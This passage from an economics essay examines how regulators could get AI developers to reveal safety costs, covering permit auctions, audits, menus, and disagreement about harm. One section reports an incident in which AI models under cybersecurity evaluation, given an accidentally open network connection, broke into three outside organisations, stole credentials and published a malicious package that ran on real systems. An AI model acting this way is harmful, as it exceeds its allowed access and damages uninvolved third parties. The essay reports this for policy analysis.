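The cartel has to find out its members' true costs, which is the regulator's problem on a smaller scale. Montero solves it by having the cartel run his auction among its members before the official one. Members report their demand to the cartel, receive the permits they would have won bidding separately, and pay what they would have paid, less an agreed share of the savings. A member that cheats by bidding for itself at the official auction loses its share of the savings, so the cartel does not depend on threats of later punishment.

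All this requires members to pay one another. If they can't, perhaps because a competition authority is watching, a cruder agreement may be the best they can do. Suppose each developer asks for ten fewer permits than it wants at every price. The regulator then issues 40 permits at $40 million each, and each developer's total cost falls from $1,667 million to $1,567 million. Society loses $100 million overall, although the error reduces risk.

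Montero doubts that such an agreement would last. Each developer could save another $75 million by secretly bidding its true demand curve, and its partner could not detect this without knowing that curve. This reasoning is less convincing if the developers agree on quantities. If each promises to take 20 permits at any price, the other can check that promise as soon as the regulator publishes the results, without knowing its partner's costs. In the example, this agreement would reduce each developer's total cost to $1,500 million. If the auction takes place every year, the developers could also punish a breach in the next one.

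Montero has shown that the best possible cartel would not distort the cap, but not that every cartel would be of this kind. The 1980 tax is more vulnerable to collusion, because even the best cartel distorts the result. The deduction Aᵢ depends on what the other developers report, so cartel members can raise one another's deductions by exaggerating their costs. Setting Aᵢ to zero would remove the problem, but in the example each developer would then pay $1,875 million instead of $1,042 million.

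### Where the money goes

The auction leaves the regulator with a surplus, which in the two-developer example is $2,083 million. Developers would like it back. The regulator can't simply hand it out in proportion to permits bought, because that would change what a permit costs and bring back the incentive to lie. Montero proves that no adjustment can return exactly the whole surplus and still lead to the best outcome. (Paybacks have a cost of their own if the government would otherwise use the money to lower taxes, which the next section takes up.)

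He offers an approximate solution, in which the regulator calculates what each of the other developers would have paid if developer i had not taken part, and gives developer i the average of these amounts. Developer i's report doesn't affect this refund, so honesty is still its best choice. With straight-line curves and identical firms, the refunds are between 60% and 150% of the payments with three firms, and between 90% and 111% with ten. A regulator that must not run a deficit could announce in advance that it will pay out only a fixed fraction of each refund.

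With ten identical developers in the running example, each would pay about $243 million and receive about $242 million. Nearly all of its remaining cost would be the $125 million it spends on safety. This would suit governments that prefer free allocation, since developers would pay almost nothing net for their permits but would still have a reason to report honestly.

Refunds create two new problems, the first of which arises when developers differ in size. The small developer in the earlier example would pay $472 million and receive $988 million, while the large one would pay $1,333 million and receive $139 million. Tiny companies might join the scheme just to collect a refund. The regulator could instead base refunds on each developer's past size, as long as no developer's own report affects its refund.

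The second difficulty is collusion. Each developer's refund depends on what the others report, so the ten developers can raise one another's refunds by exaggerating together. If this raises the cap from 50 to 70, the refunds still cover nearly everything they pay for permits, so as a group they gain almost as much from exaggerating as they would if permits were free.

### Letting developers report on each other

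Duggan and Roberts, in *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution* (2002), remove a firm's influence over its own price in another way. Each firm chooses a number of permits for itself and reports a number for one neighbour. The regulator sets the firm's price at the marginal harm from the total number of permits, calculating that total with the number a neighbour reported for the firm instead of the firm's own choice. A firm also pays a penalty if the number it reports for its neighbour differs from what that neighbour buys.

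In the two-developer example, each buys 25 permits and reports 25 for the other. Marginal harm at 50 permits is $50 million, so each pays $1,250 million and there is no payback. If developer 1 bought only 20 permits, its price per permit would still be $50 million, because the regulator would use the 25 that developer 2 reported for it. Developer 1 therefore gains nothing by asking for fewer permits than it wants. Duggan and Roberts prove that this is the only equilibrium, whereas the 1980 tax also allows inefficient ones.

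Their scheme can return all the money to the firms if there are at least three of them. Each firm receives an amount equal to another firm's payment, calculated without the recipient's report. The scheme can also deter collusion between any two firms by having two neighbours report on each firm and fining firms when the reports disagree. The analysis does not cover larger cartels.

This relies on firms knowing one another's costs. OpenAI would have to know how many permits Anthropic wanted at the clearing price. That number depends partly on unverifiable costs such as delay. A working-paper version of *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution* also has a scheme for firms that don't fully know one another's costs, but it needs an extra condition on how those costs differ.

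The regulator also learns less than it would from an auction. At best, it learns how many permits each developer wants at one price. A truthful demand schedule shows how many the developer wants at a range of prices, including those that would apply if the regulator later revised its estimate of harm.

### The laboratory test

In *Tell the Truth or Not* (2019), Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues tested Montero's auction on 623 undergraduates at a Malaysian university. Each student played a firm in a market of one, two or three firms. The regulator knew how fast each firm's costs rose but not how much the firm would pollute without regulation, which was 18, 22 or 26 units. The students reported this amount, and the regulator used their reports to set the number of permits and the price.

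In some markets the permits were free, in others firms paid the full price, and in the rest they received Montero's paybacks. The number and size of firms also varied, making 27 versions of the experiment. Students played three practice rounds and 20 rounds for money, with an on-screen calculator that showed what different reports would earn them. The table shows averages for the last ten rounds. Efficiency is the lowest possible sum of harm and safety costs divided by the actual sum, so the highest possible value is 1.

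| Rule | Firms | Average report compared with the truth | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free permits | 1 | 93% to 100% too high | 0.50–0.54 |
| Free permits | 2 | 162% to 246% too high | 0.32–0.39 |
| Free permits | 3 | 221% to 296% too high | 0.30–0.31 |
| Full price | 1 | 29% to 33% too low | 0.90–0.91 |
| Full price | 2 | 3% to 15% too low | 0.97–0.98 |
| Full price | 3 | 7% to 12% too low | 0.99 |
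| Montero's paybacks | 1 | within about 1% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Montero's paybacks | 2 | 3% too low to 8% too high | 0.92–0.99 |
| Montero's paybacks | 3 | 1% to 2% too low | 0.98–0.99 |

Free permits did by far the worst. Firms exaggerated so much that total costs with three firms were more than three times as high as necessary. Firms may also have exaggerated outside the laboratory. Requate and colleagues report that the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed power companies before it launched the sulphur dioxide market, and that the companies' cost estimates were much too high. The researchers acknowledge that the companies may have misjudged their costs rather than misstated them.

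Under Montero's rules, average reports were close to the truth almost everywhere. Requate and colleagues describe firms as "almost always" truthful based on averages and on tests that found no significant difference from the truth, but they don't give the share of reports that were exactly true. Individual markets could still be inefficient. When two firms each had a true value of 22, the average report was 21.5, but reports varied so much (a standard deviation of about 4) that efficiency was only 0.92, the lowest for any version with paybacks.

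The students did not manage to collude. Two firms with a true value of 22 would have earned the most under Montero's rules if both had reported about 14.7, far below what the students reported. This supports Montero's view that cartels without side payments are fragile, though students in a short experiment have less time and less money at stake than companies that meet at auction every year.

The most important result for policy is that paybacks improved efficiency only when there was a single firm. With two or three firms, charging the full price did just as well. Requate and colleagues reported this in their first version in 2018 and reached the same conclusion in the journal article. They call it a surprise, but their theory predicts that charging two firms the full price raises total costs by only about 1%. Differences between groups of students could easily hide an effect that small.

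A scheme can also be highly efficient even when the reports contain a sizeable error. In the running example, two developers that pay the full price understate their demand by about 14%. The regulator issues 43 permits instead of 50, yet harm and safety costs together rise by only 2%, because permits near the best cap are worth about as much as the harm they allow. A regulator that cares only about total cost can ignore the error, but it matters to one that wants to know what safety costs, because its estimate will be off by about 14%.

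The experiment also favored the full-price rule because students could report only one number, which let them shift their demand curves but not make them steeper. In a real auction, bidders submit whole schedules and have more ways to push the price down. André García, Mazón Calpena and Álvarez González (2019), in *Assigning pollution permits*, study an auction in which firms choose straight-line schedules and everyone pays the same price. They find a range of equilibria, only one of which keeps safety costs as low as possible. Having many bidders is not enough to guarantee that equilibrium. Firms' costs must also be unrelated to one another, which is unlikely for AI developers that use the same chips and similar methods.

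Khezr and MacKenzie, in *An efficient and implementable auction for environmental rights*, propose restricting bids instead of paying money back. If the regulator limits how many bids each buyer can submit and adjusts the permit supply afterwards, truthful bidding becomes each buyer's best choice even though all buyers pay the same price, and the auction raises more money than the usual kind. The rule is simpler than Montero's, but a developer limited to a few bids reveals only a few points on its permit demand curve.

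## Audits and menus for cost claims

Kwerel's scheme and Montero's auction give developers a reason to report their costs honestly even if the regulator checks none of the reports. If the regulator can check some reports, even unreliably, it can fine developers for the lies it finds. It can also offer a menu of options instead of asking for reports, such as more money for more safety work, so that developers reveal their costs by what they choose.

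### A small chance of being caught

Fines alone would have to be very large to deter developers from lying about their costs. If a lie is worth $400 million to a developer and an inspection has a 1% chance of exposing it, the fine has to exceed $40 billion, more than twice what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026.

*Getting Polluters to Tell the Truth* (Caffera and Dubra, 2006) describes a way to get firms to report their costs truthfully using only tiny fines, provided that several firms have the same costs and know it. The regulator groups firms with identical costs into what the paper calls an industry, and each firm reports its costs. The regulator works out which emissions standard each report would justify and imposes the strictest on the whole industry. It then inspects one firm, usually the one whose report would justify the least strict standard, because that firm is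 the most likely to be exaggerating. The inspection often reveals nothing, but if it shows that the report was false, the firm pays a fine.

The same rule could set a cap on free permits. Suppose the regulator treats the lower report from the previous section's two identical developers as true for both, and gives each developer half of the resulting cap. Honest reports lead to 50 permits. If only one developer exaggerates its costs, it risks a fine and gains nothing, because its rival's report still sets the cap. If it understates its costs, it gets fewer permits. So each developer does best by reporting honestly when the other does.

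Suppose both developers exaggerate enough to raise the cap to 70, which saves each of them $400 million. The fine is $10 million, and an inspection has a 1% chance of exposing a lie. The regulator inspects the developer with the higher report three times out of four, or tosses a coin if the reports are equal. If their reports are equal, each developer expects to pay $50,000 in fines. If developer 1 lowers its report just enough to cut the cap by a thousandth of a permit, its safety costs rise by about $15,000, but its chance of inspection halves, which saves it $25,000 in expected fines. Developer 2 then has a reason to report even lower costs. Caffera and Dubra liken this to price competition and prove that truthful reporting is the only equilibrium, whereas Kwerel's scheme also allows equilibria in which the developers' lies offset each other.

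The incentive is very small, though. Developer 1 gains $10,000 by undercutting its rival and puts a $400 million saving at risk if the two will face the same choice next year. Caffera and Dubra acknowledge that their model covers a single round and that firms might keep exaggerating in repeated rounds. Where a regulator strongly suspects collusion, for example because there are few firms, they think it may do better to estimate costs itself. Frontier AI also has few firms. In a later version of the work, *Mechanism Design when players' preferences and information coincide*, Caffera, Dubra and Figueroa (2016) defend the scheme by pointing out that an agreement to lie has to include every firm, since a single honest report is enough to set the right standard.

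Agreements that include every relevant firm are plausible. *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation* studies three German carmakers that agreed to fit small tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. It estimates that the agreement cut their expected penalties by €188 million to €976 million or more, because breaking the rules together was less risky than doing so alone. The carmakers were hiding pollution, not misreporting costs, but Caffera and Dubra's scheme works only if the opposite holds and each firm feels safer breaking away from the others.

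AI developers may also get more opportunities to talk to each other. Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, criticises a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the US government to exempt AI companies from competition law so that they could coordinate on slowing development. Companies that met to discuss how much to slow down could hardly avoid discussing what it would cost them.

### When costs differ or nobody can check them

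The Journal of Environmental Economics and Management (2007) rejected Caffera and Dubra's paper, mainly because of its two special assumptions. A reviewer argued in the *Referee Report on "Getting Polluters to Tell the Truth"* that firms in one industry will not have identical costs even if they buy the same equipment. Cutting pollution can also mean producing less, and the profit lost depends on the firm's products, location and other costs. The reviewer added that the scheme fails when costs differ even slightly.

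To see why, suppose the example changes so that safety is cheaper for developer 2, which then wants ten fewer permits than developer 1 at every price. The best cap is now 45. If both report honestly, the regulator applies developer 2's report to both and issues only 40 permits. But if developer 2 reports almost the same costs as developer 1, the cap rises to about 50. Developer 2 then saves about $175 million in safety costs and expects to pay about $25,000 in fines. Inspecting developer 1 turns up nothing, because it told the truth.

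Caffera and colleagues answer with an example in which two players' costs differ slightly and honesty is still the only equilibrium. The regulator accepts reports that are close together and pays each player according to its own report. But their proof requires the possible error in each player's costs to be less than a sixth of the expected fine. With a $10 million fine and a 1% chance of exposure, that limit is just under $17,000. Two AI developers' losses from the same delay could easily differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

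Caffera and Dubra's better defence for pollution is that regulators often work process by process. A shoemaker and a car-seat maker both tan hides, for example, and may pay about the same to clean up after tanning. A fixed difference in costs also does no harm, because if one firm pays $5 million more than another for the same equipment at every level of pollution, their marginal costs are still equal.

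For AI, the closest equivalent would be a narrow task such as running a specified classifier on specified chips. "Monitoring" would be too broad, given how much OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems differ. An auditor with access to logs could check reports about the narrow task, and developers' costs for it might be nearly equal. The scheme works best for such costs, but the regulator also needs it least for them, because it could estimate them fairly well by running the classifier itself.

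It also needs some chance, however small, that an inspection will expose a false report. Caffera and Dubra show that without that chance, all firms can claim costs so high that the resulting standard does not restrict them. The journal's reviewer could not see how an audit would measure the profit from output a firm never produced. AI delays present the same difficulty.

An inspector can catch a false claim without establishing the true cost. If a developer claims that a delay cost $400 million and the inspector finds a forecast of $100 million that the developer gave its own board, the claim misstates what the developer believed, which might be enough for a fine. But a developer that expects inspections can leave such forecasts unwritten, or write high ones. Whether a regulator could count on even a 1% chance of catching a false claim would depend on how much the developer needs honest forecasts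 for its own planning.

### Why revealing low costs is expensive

A regulator can also pay developers for safety work, for example through a tax credit, but it then has to decide how much to offer without knowing what the work costs. Suppose a safety measure is worth $110 million to society and is equally likely to cost a developer $40 million or $80 million. Suppose too that each dollar the government pays out costs society an extra 30 cents, because taxes discourage some useful work and investment.

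If the regulator offers $80 million, the developer accepts whether its costs are high or low. Society gains $110 million, the work costs $60 million on average, and raising the money costs another $24 million, so the net gain is $26 million. If the regulator offers $40 million, only a low-cost developer accepts. The net gain is then $58 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $29 million on average. The regulator therefore does better with the lower offer, even though a high-cost developer won't adopt the measure.

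If the regulator knew the developer's costs, it would buy the measure whether they were high or low. Paying a high-cost developer $80 million would still leave a net gain of $6 million. But the regulator cannot offer $80 million to that developer alone, because a low-cost developer would take the same offer and keep $40 million as an information rent. The rent is only a transfer from taxpayers to the developer, but raising the money for it costs society $12 million, and this loss is as likely as the $6 million gain.

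The result depends on the cost of public money. Below 25 cents per dollar, the regulator should offer $80 million. Above 37.5 cents, the high-cost developer's measure would not be worth buying even if the regulator knew the developer's costs. Private information causes the regulator to give up a worthwhile measure only between those values. The result also depends on how likely high costs are. At 30 cents, the higher offer is better if more than two thirds of developers have high costs.

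David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out the general version in 1982, for a regulated monopoly with unknown costs. Their regulator values a dollar of company profit less than a dollar for consumers, which makes rents costly, much as taxes do. The regulator gets less output from a high-cost company than it would if it knew the costs, because this makes posing as a high-cost company less attractive to a low-cost one. Daniel Spulber applied this kind of analysis to pollution in 1988. Caffera and Dubra remark that his scheme, unlike theirs, does not achieve the outcome a fully informed regulator would choose.

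In a permit auction, developers pay the regulator, so concern about public money can have the opposite effect. A regulator that wants revenue may withhold permits to keep their price up, which would lead to more safety than is optimal given the cost and harm curves.

Montero's paybacks return money that could have lowered taxes, but in the two-developer example they increase revenue because they lead developers to bid honestly. The government returns $417 million and keeps $2,083 million. Without paybacks, developers would bid low, and the government would sell 43 permits at $43 million each and collect about $1,837 million. Returning the $417 million costs society $125 million, at 30 cents per dollar, while the better cap that paybacks make possible saves only about $51 million in harm and safety costs. Those two figures don't justify abolishing the paybacks, because comparing them assumes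 that developers would still bid honestly.

### Choosing from a menu

If safety work can be done in different amounts, a regulator can often do better by making more than one offer. Suppose monitoring half of a developer's traffic is worth $80 million to society, and monitoring all of it is worth $110 million. Monitoring each half costs a low-cost developer $20 million and a high-cost developer $40 million. The regulator offers to pay $61 million for monitoring all of the traffic or $40 million for monitoring half.

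The high-cost developer would lose $19 million on the first option, so it takes the second and breaks even. The low-cost developer would make $20 million on the second and $21 million on the first, so it takes the first, monitors everything, and keeps the $21 million as rent. The regulator learns each developer's costs from its choice, and the average net gain is almost $40 million, compared with $38 million for the best single offer. If the regulator revised the menu every year, the ratchet effect described earlier would make the low-cost developer less willing to reveal its costs.

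A menu reveals developers' costs only if developers with different costs rank its options differently. If the options differed only in the number of free permits, every developer would pick the largest number and the regulator would learn nothing. This is why Caffera and colleagues turned to inspections. In their setting, all firms want the regulator to believe that their costs are high, even when they are low. A menu has to attach something unwelcome, such as a payment or extra work, to the option that developers with high costs want most. Montero's auction also does this by charging for each additional permit.

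Ofgem, which regulates Britain's gas and electricity networks, has used a menu on a large scale. It limits what network companies can charge customers according to how much they say they will need to spend, so they have a reason to ask for too much. In its 2004 review of electricity distribution, Ofgem compared each company's forecast of capital spending with an estimate by consultants. A company that forecast more got a larger allowance, but a smaller fixed payment and a smaller share of any savings.

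The table shows part of the menu. Amounts are in millions of pounds for each £100 million of the consultants' estimate.

| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending allowance | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Share of savings or overspending | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Fixed payment | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| Reward if it spends 100 | **4.5** | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Reward if it spends 120 | −3.5 | **−2.4** | −3.4 |
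| Reward if it spends 140 | −11.5 | −8.4 | **−7.4** |

A company that expects to spend 120 loses least by forecasting 120. If it forecasts 100, it bears 40% of a large overspend. If it forecasts 140, it pays a penalty of 2.4 at the outset. The same holds in the other two rows, so a company always does best to forecast what it expects to spend. It still earns more if it spends less, so it has a reason to look for savings.

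Companies still had a reason to mislead the consultants, because the menu's rewards depended on the consultants' estimate. Suppose a company that will spend £120 million persuades the consultants that the normal cost is £120 million, when it is really £100 million. The company then counts as one that forecasts and spends exactly the estimated amount, and it earns £5.4 million instead of losing £2.4 million.

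The results were mixed at best. Ofgem kept a version of the menu, later called the Information Quality Incentive, for the price controls that began in 2013. Companies generally spent less than their allowances and earned more than Ofgem had expected. This suggests that they exaggerated their expected costs, but they may also have found real savings, as a menu that rewards savings should encourage them to do. Ofgem dropped the menu for the controls that started in 2021. It now rewards or penalises companies for the quality of their business plans, and lets them keep a larger share of savings on costs that it can estimate with confidence.

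An AI regulator could copy this menu only for costs that it can estimate beforehand and measure afterwards. Computing costs for safety monitoring might qualify, although the regulator would need to revise its estimate often. Lost sales would not qualify because the regulator would never see the actual figure, which the last three rows of the table depend on.

### What recent AI proposals reveal

Several authors have proposed schemes that would lead AI developers to disclose private information, but none of the four below would reveal what safety costs the developers.

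In a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, the economist Roland Fryer lists true costs among the things regulators often cannot observe, but his proposed menu sorts developers by risk. A developer can give a certified auditor full access in return for lighter rules, or it can disclose nothing and be strictly liable for any damage, with penalties matched to the cost to society. A dangerous developer would fare badly in the audit, so it should choose liability.

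Cost can affect the choice between an audit and liability in ways that make the choice hard to interpret. A safe developer with valuable trade secrets may choose liability just to keep an auditor from seeing them, and a regulator would mistake it for a risky one. Two developers that both choose the audit may also have spent very different amounts to become safe.

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose a menu of licences that separates developers who comply with a rule from those who don't. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence that caps its price according to how its system performs on a test. Suppose, to simplify, that the fee is $10 million and that a licence lets a developer earn $40 million if its system passes and nothing if it fails. If a system that breaks the rule passes 20% of the time, its developer expects to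 earn $8 million, which is less than the fee, and stays out. A developer whose system obeys the rule and passes 90% of the time expects to earn $36 million and enters.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if, roughly, every mixture of systems that break the rule also breaks it. Suppose the rule requires 70% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90% for the first group and 60% for the second, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that picks between them at random for each request scores 75% for both groups and passes, without improving either model.

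When the scheme works, a developer's decision to enter shows that its system complies. The regulator learns nothing about how much the developer spent on compliance, because the licences depend only on test results. The regulator could count how many developers enter under a stricter rule, but a developer might stay out because compliance was too expensive or because it expected few customers.

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) deals more directly with costs, because the bids are money spent on safety. Developers submit their models, and the regulator rejects any that fall below a minimum safety level. It then pairs the accepted models at random and gives a bonus, such as a tax credit, to the developer of the safer model in each pair. Economists call this an all-pay auction because no developer gets back what it spent. In the paper's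 simulations, the auction raised safety compliance by more than 20% compared with simpler rules.

The regulator finds out how safe each AI model is. It can work out what a developer spent only because the auction analysis assumes that a given level of safety costs every developer the same known amount. Developers keep private how much they would gain from releasing their models and from winning the bonus. If costs also differed, the regulator could not tell from the auction alone whether a low safety level came from a developer whose safety work is expensive or from one that expects little profit.

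The last proposal elicits estimates of risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against AI disasters that no private insurer could cover, and charge them a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on a regular survey in which experts, including the developers themselves, estimate the risk and predict how others will answer. Under the scoring method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents earn more when their own answer is more common than the group predicted. If respondents expected 20% of the group to choose a particular estimate and 30% did, those who chose it get a reward. Honesty is then the best strategy for a respondent who expects most others to be honest and has no other reason to lie.

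Developers have another reason to report low risk, since a lower risk estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests leaving a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee, ensuring that independent experts far outnumber developers, and heavily fining collusion. Those safeguards would not work for a survey about costs, because independent experts have no inside knowledge of what a delay would cost OpenAI, and most of the few people with that knowledge work there.

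A survey of this kind could still help a regulator choose a cap, because it is relevant to marginal harm, which the running example assumes is known. Developers may have private information about marginal harm too. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) argues against a simple tax on AI partly on the grounds that the regulator can't observe how risky developers expect their own systems to be.

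## Where the assumptions fail for AI developers

Montero's auction gives developers a good reason to state their costs honestly, but the regulator must also be able to measure what the permits cover and know how much harm each unit does. Developers should see the risk roughly as the regulator does, and each developer's costs should not depend on what its rivals do or know. A coal-fired power station comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but AI developers are much further from meeting them.

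### Metering compute and rating risk

The risk-weighted permits Christoph proposes depend on evaluators' ratings as well as metered compute. A developer that can influence its rating gains from doing so even if it reports its costs honestly.

Suppose both developers in the two-developer example get ratings that are 20% too low, so that 0.8 permits cover one true risk unit. Both truthfully report how many permits they want. Together they ask for 80 − 0.64p permits at a price of $p million, and the regulator, believing that each permit stands for one risk unit, issues about 49. True risk is 61 units. Developers spend $761 million on safety, compared with $1,250 million under accurate ratings, and society loses about $120 million. The regulator could hardly detect the error from the permit price, which settles at $49 million instead of $50 million.

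Christoph compares the problem with banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier assets and face similar trade-offs between measurability, gaming and enforcement. He argues that imperfect pricing is still better than none. The example supports him, since harm and safety costs total $2,620 million with the flawed ratings and $5,000 million with no scheme. But the example assumes that the ratings are off by only 20%.

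### Safeguards that developers wrongly believe in

Ratings can also be wrong when nobody is gaming them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how its models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Each model was taking a test in which it had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, knew about it. The earliest incidents were in April, and Anthropic found them in late July.

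The test was not supposed to involve any real systems. In one incident, a model took login credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them. At the time of the disclosure, Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

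An outside inspector might not have noticed the problem either. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the break-ins in six of them, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Checking the machines' network connections before the tests began would have been far more effective, and Anthropic lists this among the steps that could have prevented the incidents. An AI safety audit therefore has to examine how a developer sets up its systems, as well as sample what those systems do.

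Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in, found all three incidents within two days, and published them voluntarily. Under risk-weighted permits, such a discovery could raise a developer's risk rating and require it to buy more permits, which would give it a reason not to look. A regulator could weaken this incentive by treating self-reported problems more leniently than problems that inspectors find, but developers could then get the same leniency by waiting to report until just before an inspection.

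### Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI developers often choose their own outside evaluators, as Anthropic chose Irregular. Nothing suggests that Irregular skewed its results in Anthropic's favor, but evidence from pollution audits shows that this arrangement can skew results. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

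Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
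- They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only about 56% of the repeat measurements were within it. About 37% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 10% of the repeat readings. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

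Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. Plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts because they had the most to fear from the regulator, which keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

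Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They doubt that some would work alone. Even an auditor paid from a central fund, for example, would want a reputation for leniency if plants could still choose their auditors. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

An AI regulator could copy the central fund and the random assignment fairly easily. Christoph already wants to spend some of the auction revenue on audit capacity in countries that lack it, and the same money could pay evaluators everywhere. Random assignment would be less effective in a field with few qualified evaluators, since a developer could guess which one it would get.

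The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. If its reading was very different, the auditor had probably been careless or dishonest. But two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about how dangerous an AI model is, and paying them to match each other might teach them to give the answer they expect others to give. Repeat checks would work better for narrow facts, such as whether a test machine can reach the internet, whether a classifier is running on all traffic, or how much compute a training run used.

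A regulator with few auditors also has to decide where to send them. *Inter-firm Information and Competitive Audit Mechanisms* (2020), a laboratory experiment registered with the AEA RCT Registry, compares random audits with "competitive" ones. Participants play firms that pay a tax on the emissions they report, and each round one firm in three faces an audit. Under competitive audits, a firm that reports less than the others is more likely to be audited. The researchers predict, but do not show, that competitive audits will make firms report more without changing how much they pollute if the firms know nothing about each other's emissions. If firms can see each other's emissions, the researchers expect competitive audits to reduce pollution to the best level for society. AI developers would fall somewhere between the two cases, because rivals know something about each other's products but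 little about the tests behind them.

### When the regulator is wrong about harm

The running example assumes that the regulator knows marginal harm. Suppose it believes marginal harm is x/2 when it is really x. Developers report their costs honestly, and the regulator issues permits until 100 − x = x/2, which gives about 67 permits instead of 50 and loses society about $278 million.

Every part of the auction has worked as intended, and nothing in the market reveals the mistake, because permits trade at $33 million, exactly the price the regulator predicted. In the two-developer example, paybacks save $51 million by making bids honest, and the loss here is more than five times that. A regulator with a limited budget might do better to study harm than to improve cost reports.

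A regulator that errs in the other direction, believing marginal harm is 2x, issues 33 permits and also loses $278 million. Real estimates differ by much more. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites research in which forecasters at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100 on the worst risks from AI. If one official put marginal harm at x/10 and another put it at 10x, the first would issue 91 permits and the second 9, even if both knew the developers' costs perfectly.

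The regulator could ask developers how dangerous their systems are, but developers would gain by understating the danger. If they convinced it that marginal harm was x/2, their total bill at the market price would fall from $3,750 million to $2,778 million. The payments described earlier make it worthwhile to report costs honestly, but not harm, because the payments are calculated from a harm curve that is taken as given.

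### Honest disagreement about risk

Developers may also sincerely believe that the regulator exaggerates the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues model this case, assuming that developers are at least as optimistic as society and that the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each developer is.

Suppose a product would earn its developer $60 million but might cause $1 billion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 10%, so it expects a loss of $100 million and wants to stop the release. The developer puts the chance at 2%. If the law makes the developer pay for any damage, the developer expects to pay $20 million and releases the product. Liability would lead the developer to the decision the regulator wants if the two agreed about the risk, but it fails here because the developer is more optimistic.

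A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, would prevent this release. The trouble arises with testing. In the model, a developer can first offer its product to a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is, and then release or withdraw it. A larger test is more likely to be informative but exposes more people to harm. The best size for the test, up to a maximum, is proportional to

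Λ^(1/(1−α))

where Λ is the expected later gain from the information, divided by the expected net harm per user during the test. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning something grows with the number of users.

An optimistic developer expects less harm from the test and is more confident that a profitable release will follow, so it has a higher Λ. With α = 0.5, a developer whose Λ is twice the regulator's wants a test four times as large as the regulator does. The regulator could correct this by taxing optimists at a higher rate if it knew who they were. But if it asked, developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to get the lower rate. A single tax rate has to suit developers on average, so some tests end up too large and others too small.

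Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a two-stage rule. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator first limits the number of users in a test. After the test, it either approves a full release or requires the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator does not need to know what developers believe, because every developer wants to test on at least as many users as the limit allows and therefore tests on exactly that many. The model does not include developers more cautious than the regulator, who would choose a smaller test.

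An appendix shows that a tax would work as well as a limit if it took all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong test size. The choice between a tax and a limit therefore matters less than whether the regulator, rather than each developer, picks the size.

Disagreement is less of a problem for a permit auction than for liability, because developers pay for harm at the regulator's valuation whether or not they agree with it. But their beliefs still affect their bids when they would also bear losses from an accident. Suppose a $10 million safety measure makes an accident less likely, and the accident would cost the developer itself $100 million. A developer that thinks the measure lowers the chance by one percentage point would put its net cost at $9 million, while one that thinks it lowers the chance by six points would put it at $4 million. Both would be reporting honestly, but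 the regulator couldn't tell from their bids whether they had different technology or different beliefs.

### Tests that can cause harm themselves

The two-stage rule limits harm by limiting users, because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that damage during a test is proportional to the number of people using the product. They give Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a test. But when Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during a test, they had no ordinary users. The people whose systems ran the malicious package had never agreed to take part in a test. A limit on users would not have protected them, and a test of a more capable model could do far more damage.

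The rule also assumes that a developer can withdraw a product that turns out to be harmful. If a release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes an AI model for anyone to download, learning about the harm afterwards has no value in the analysis behind the rule. The regulator then only has to compare expected benefits with expected harm and allow or forbid the release.

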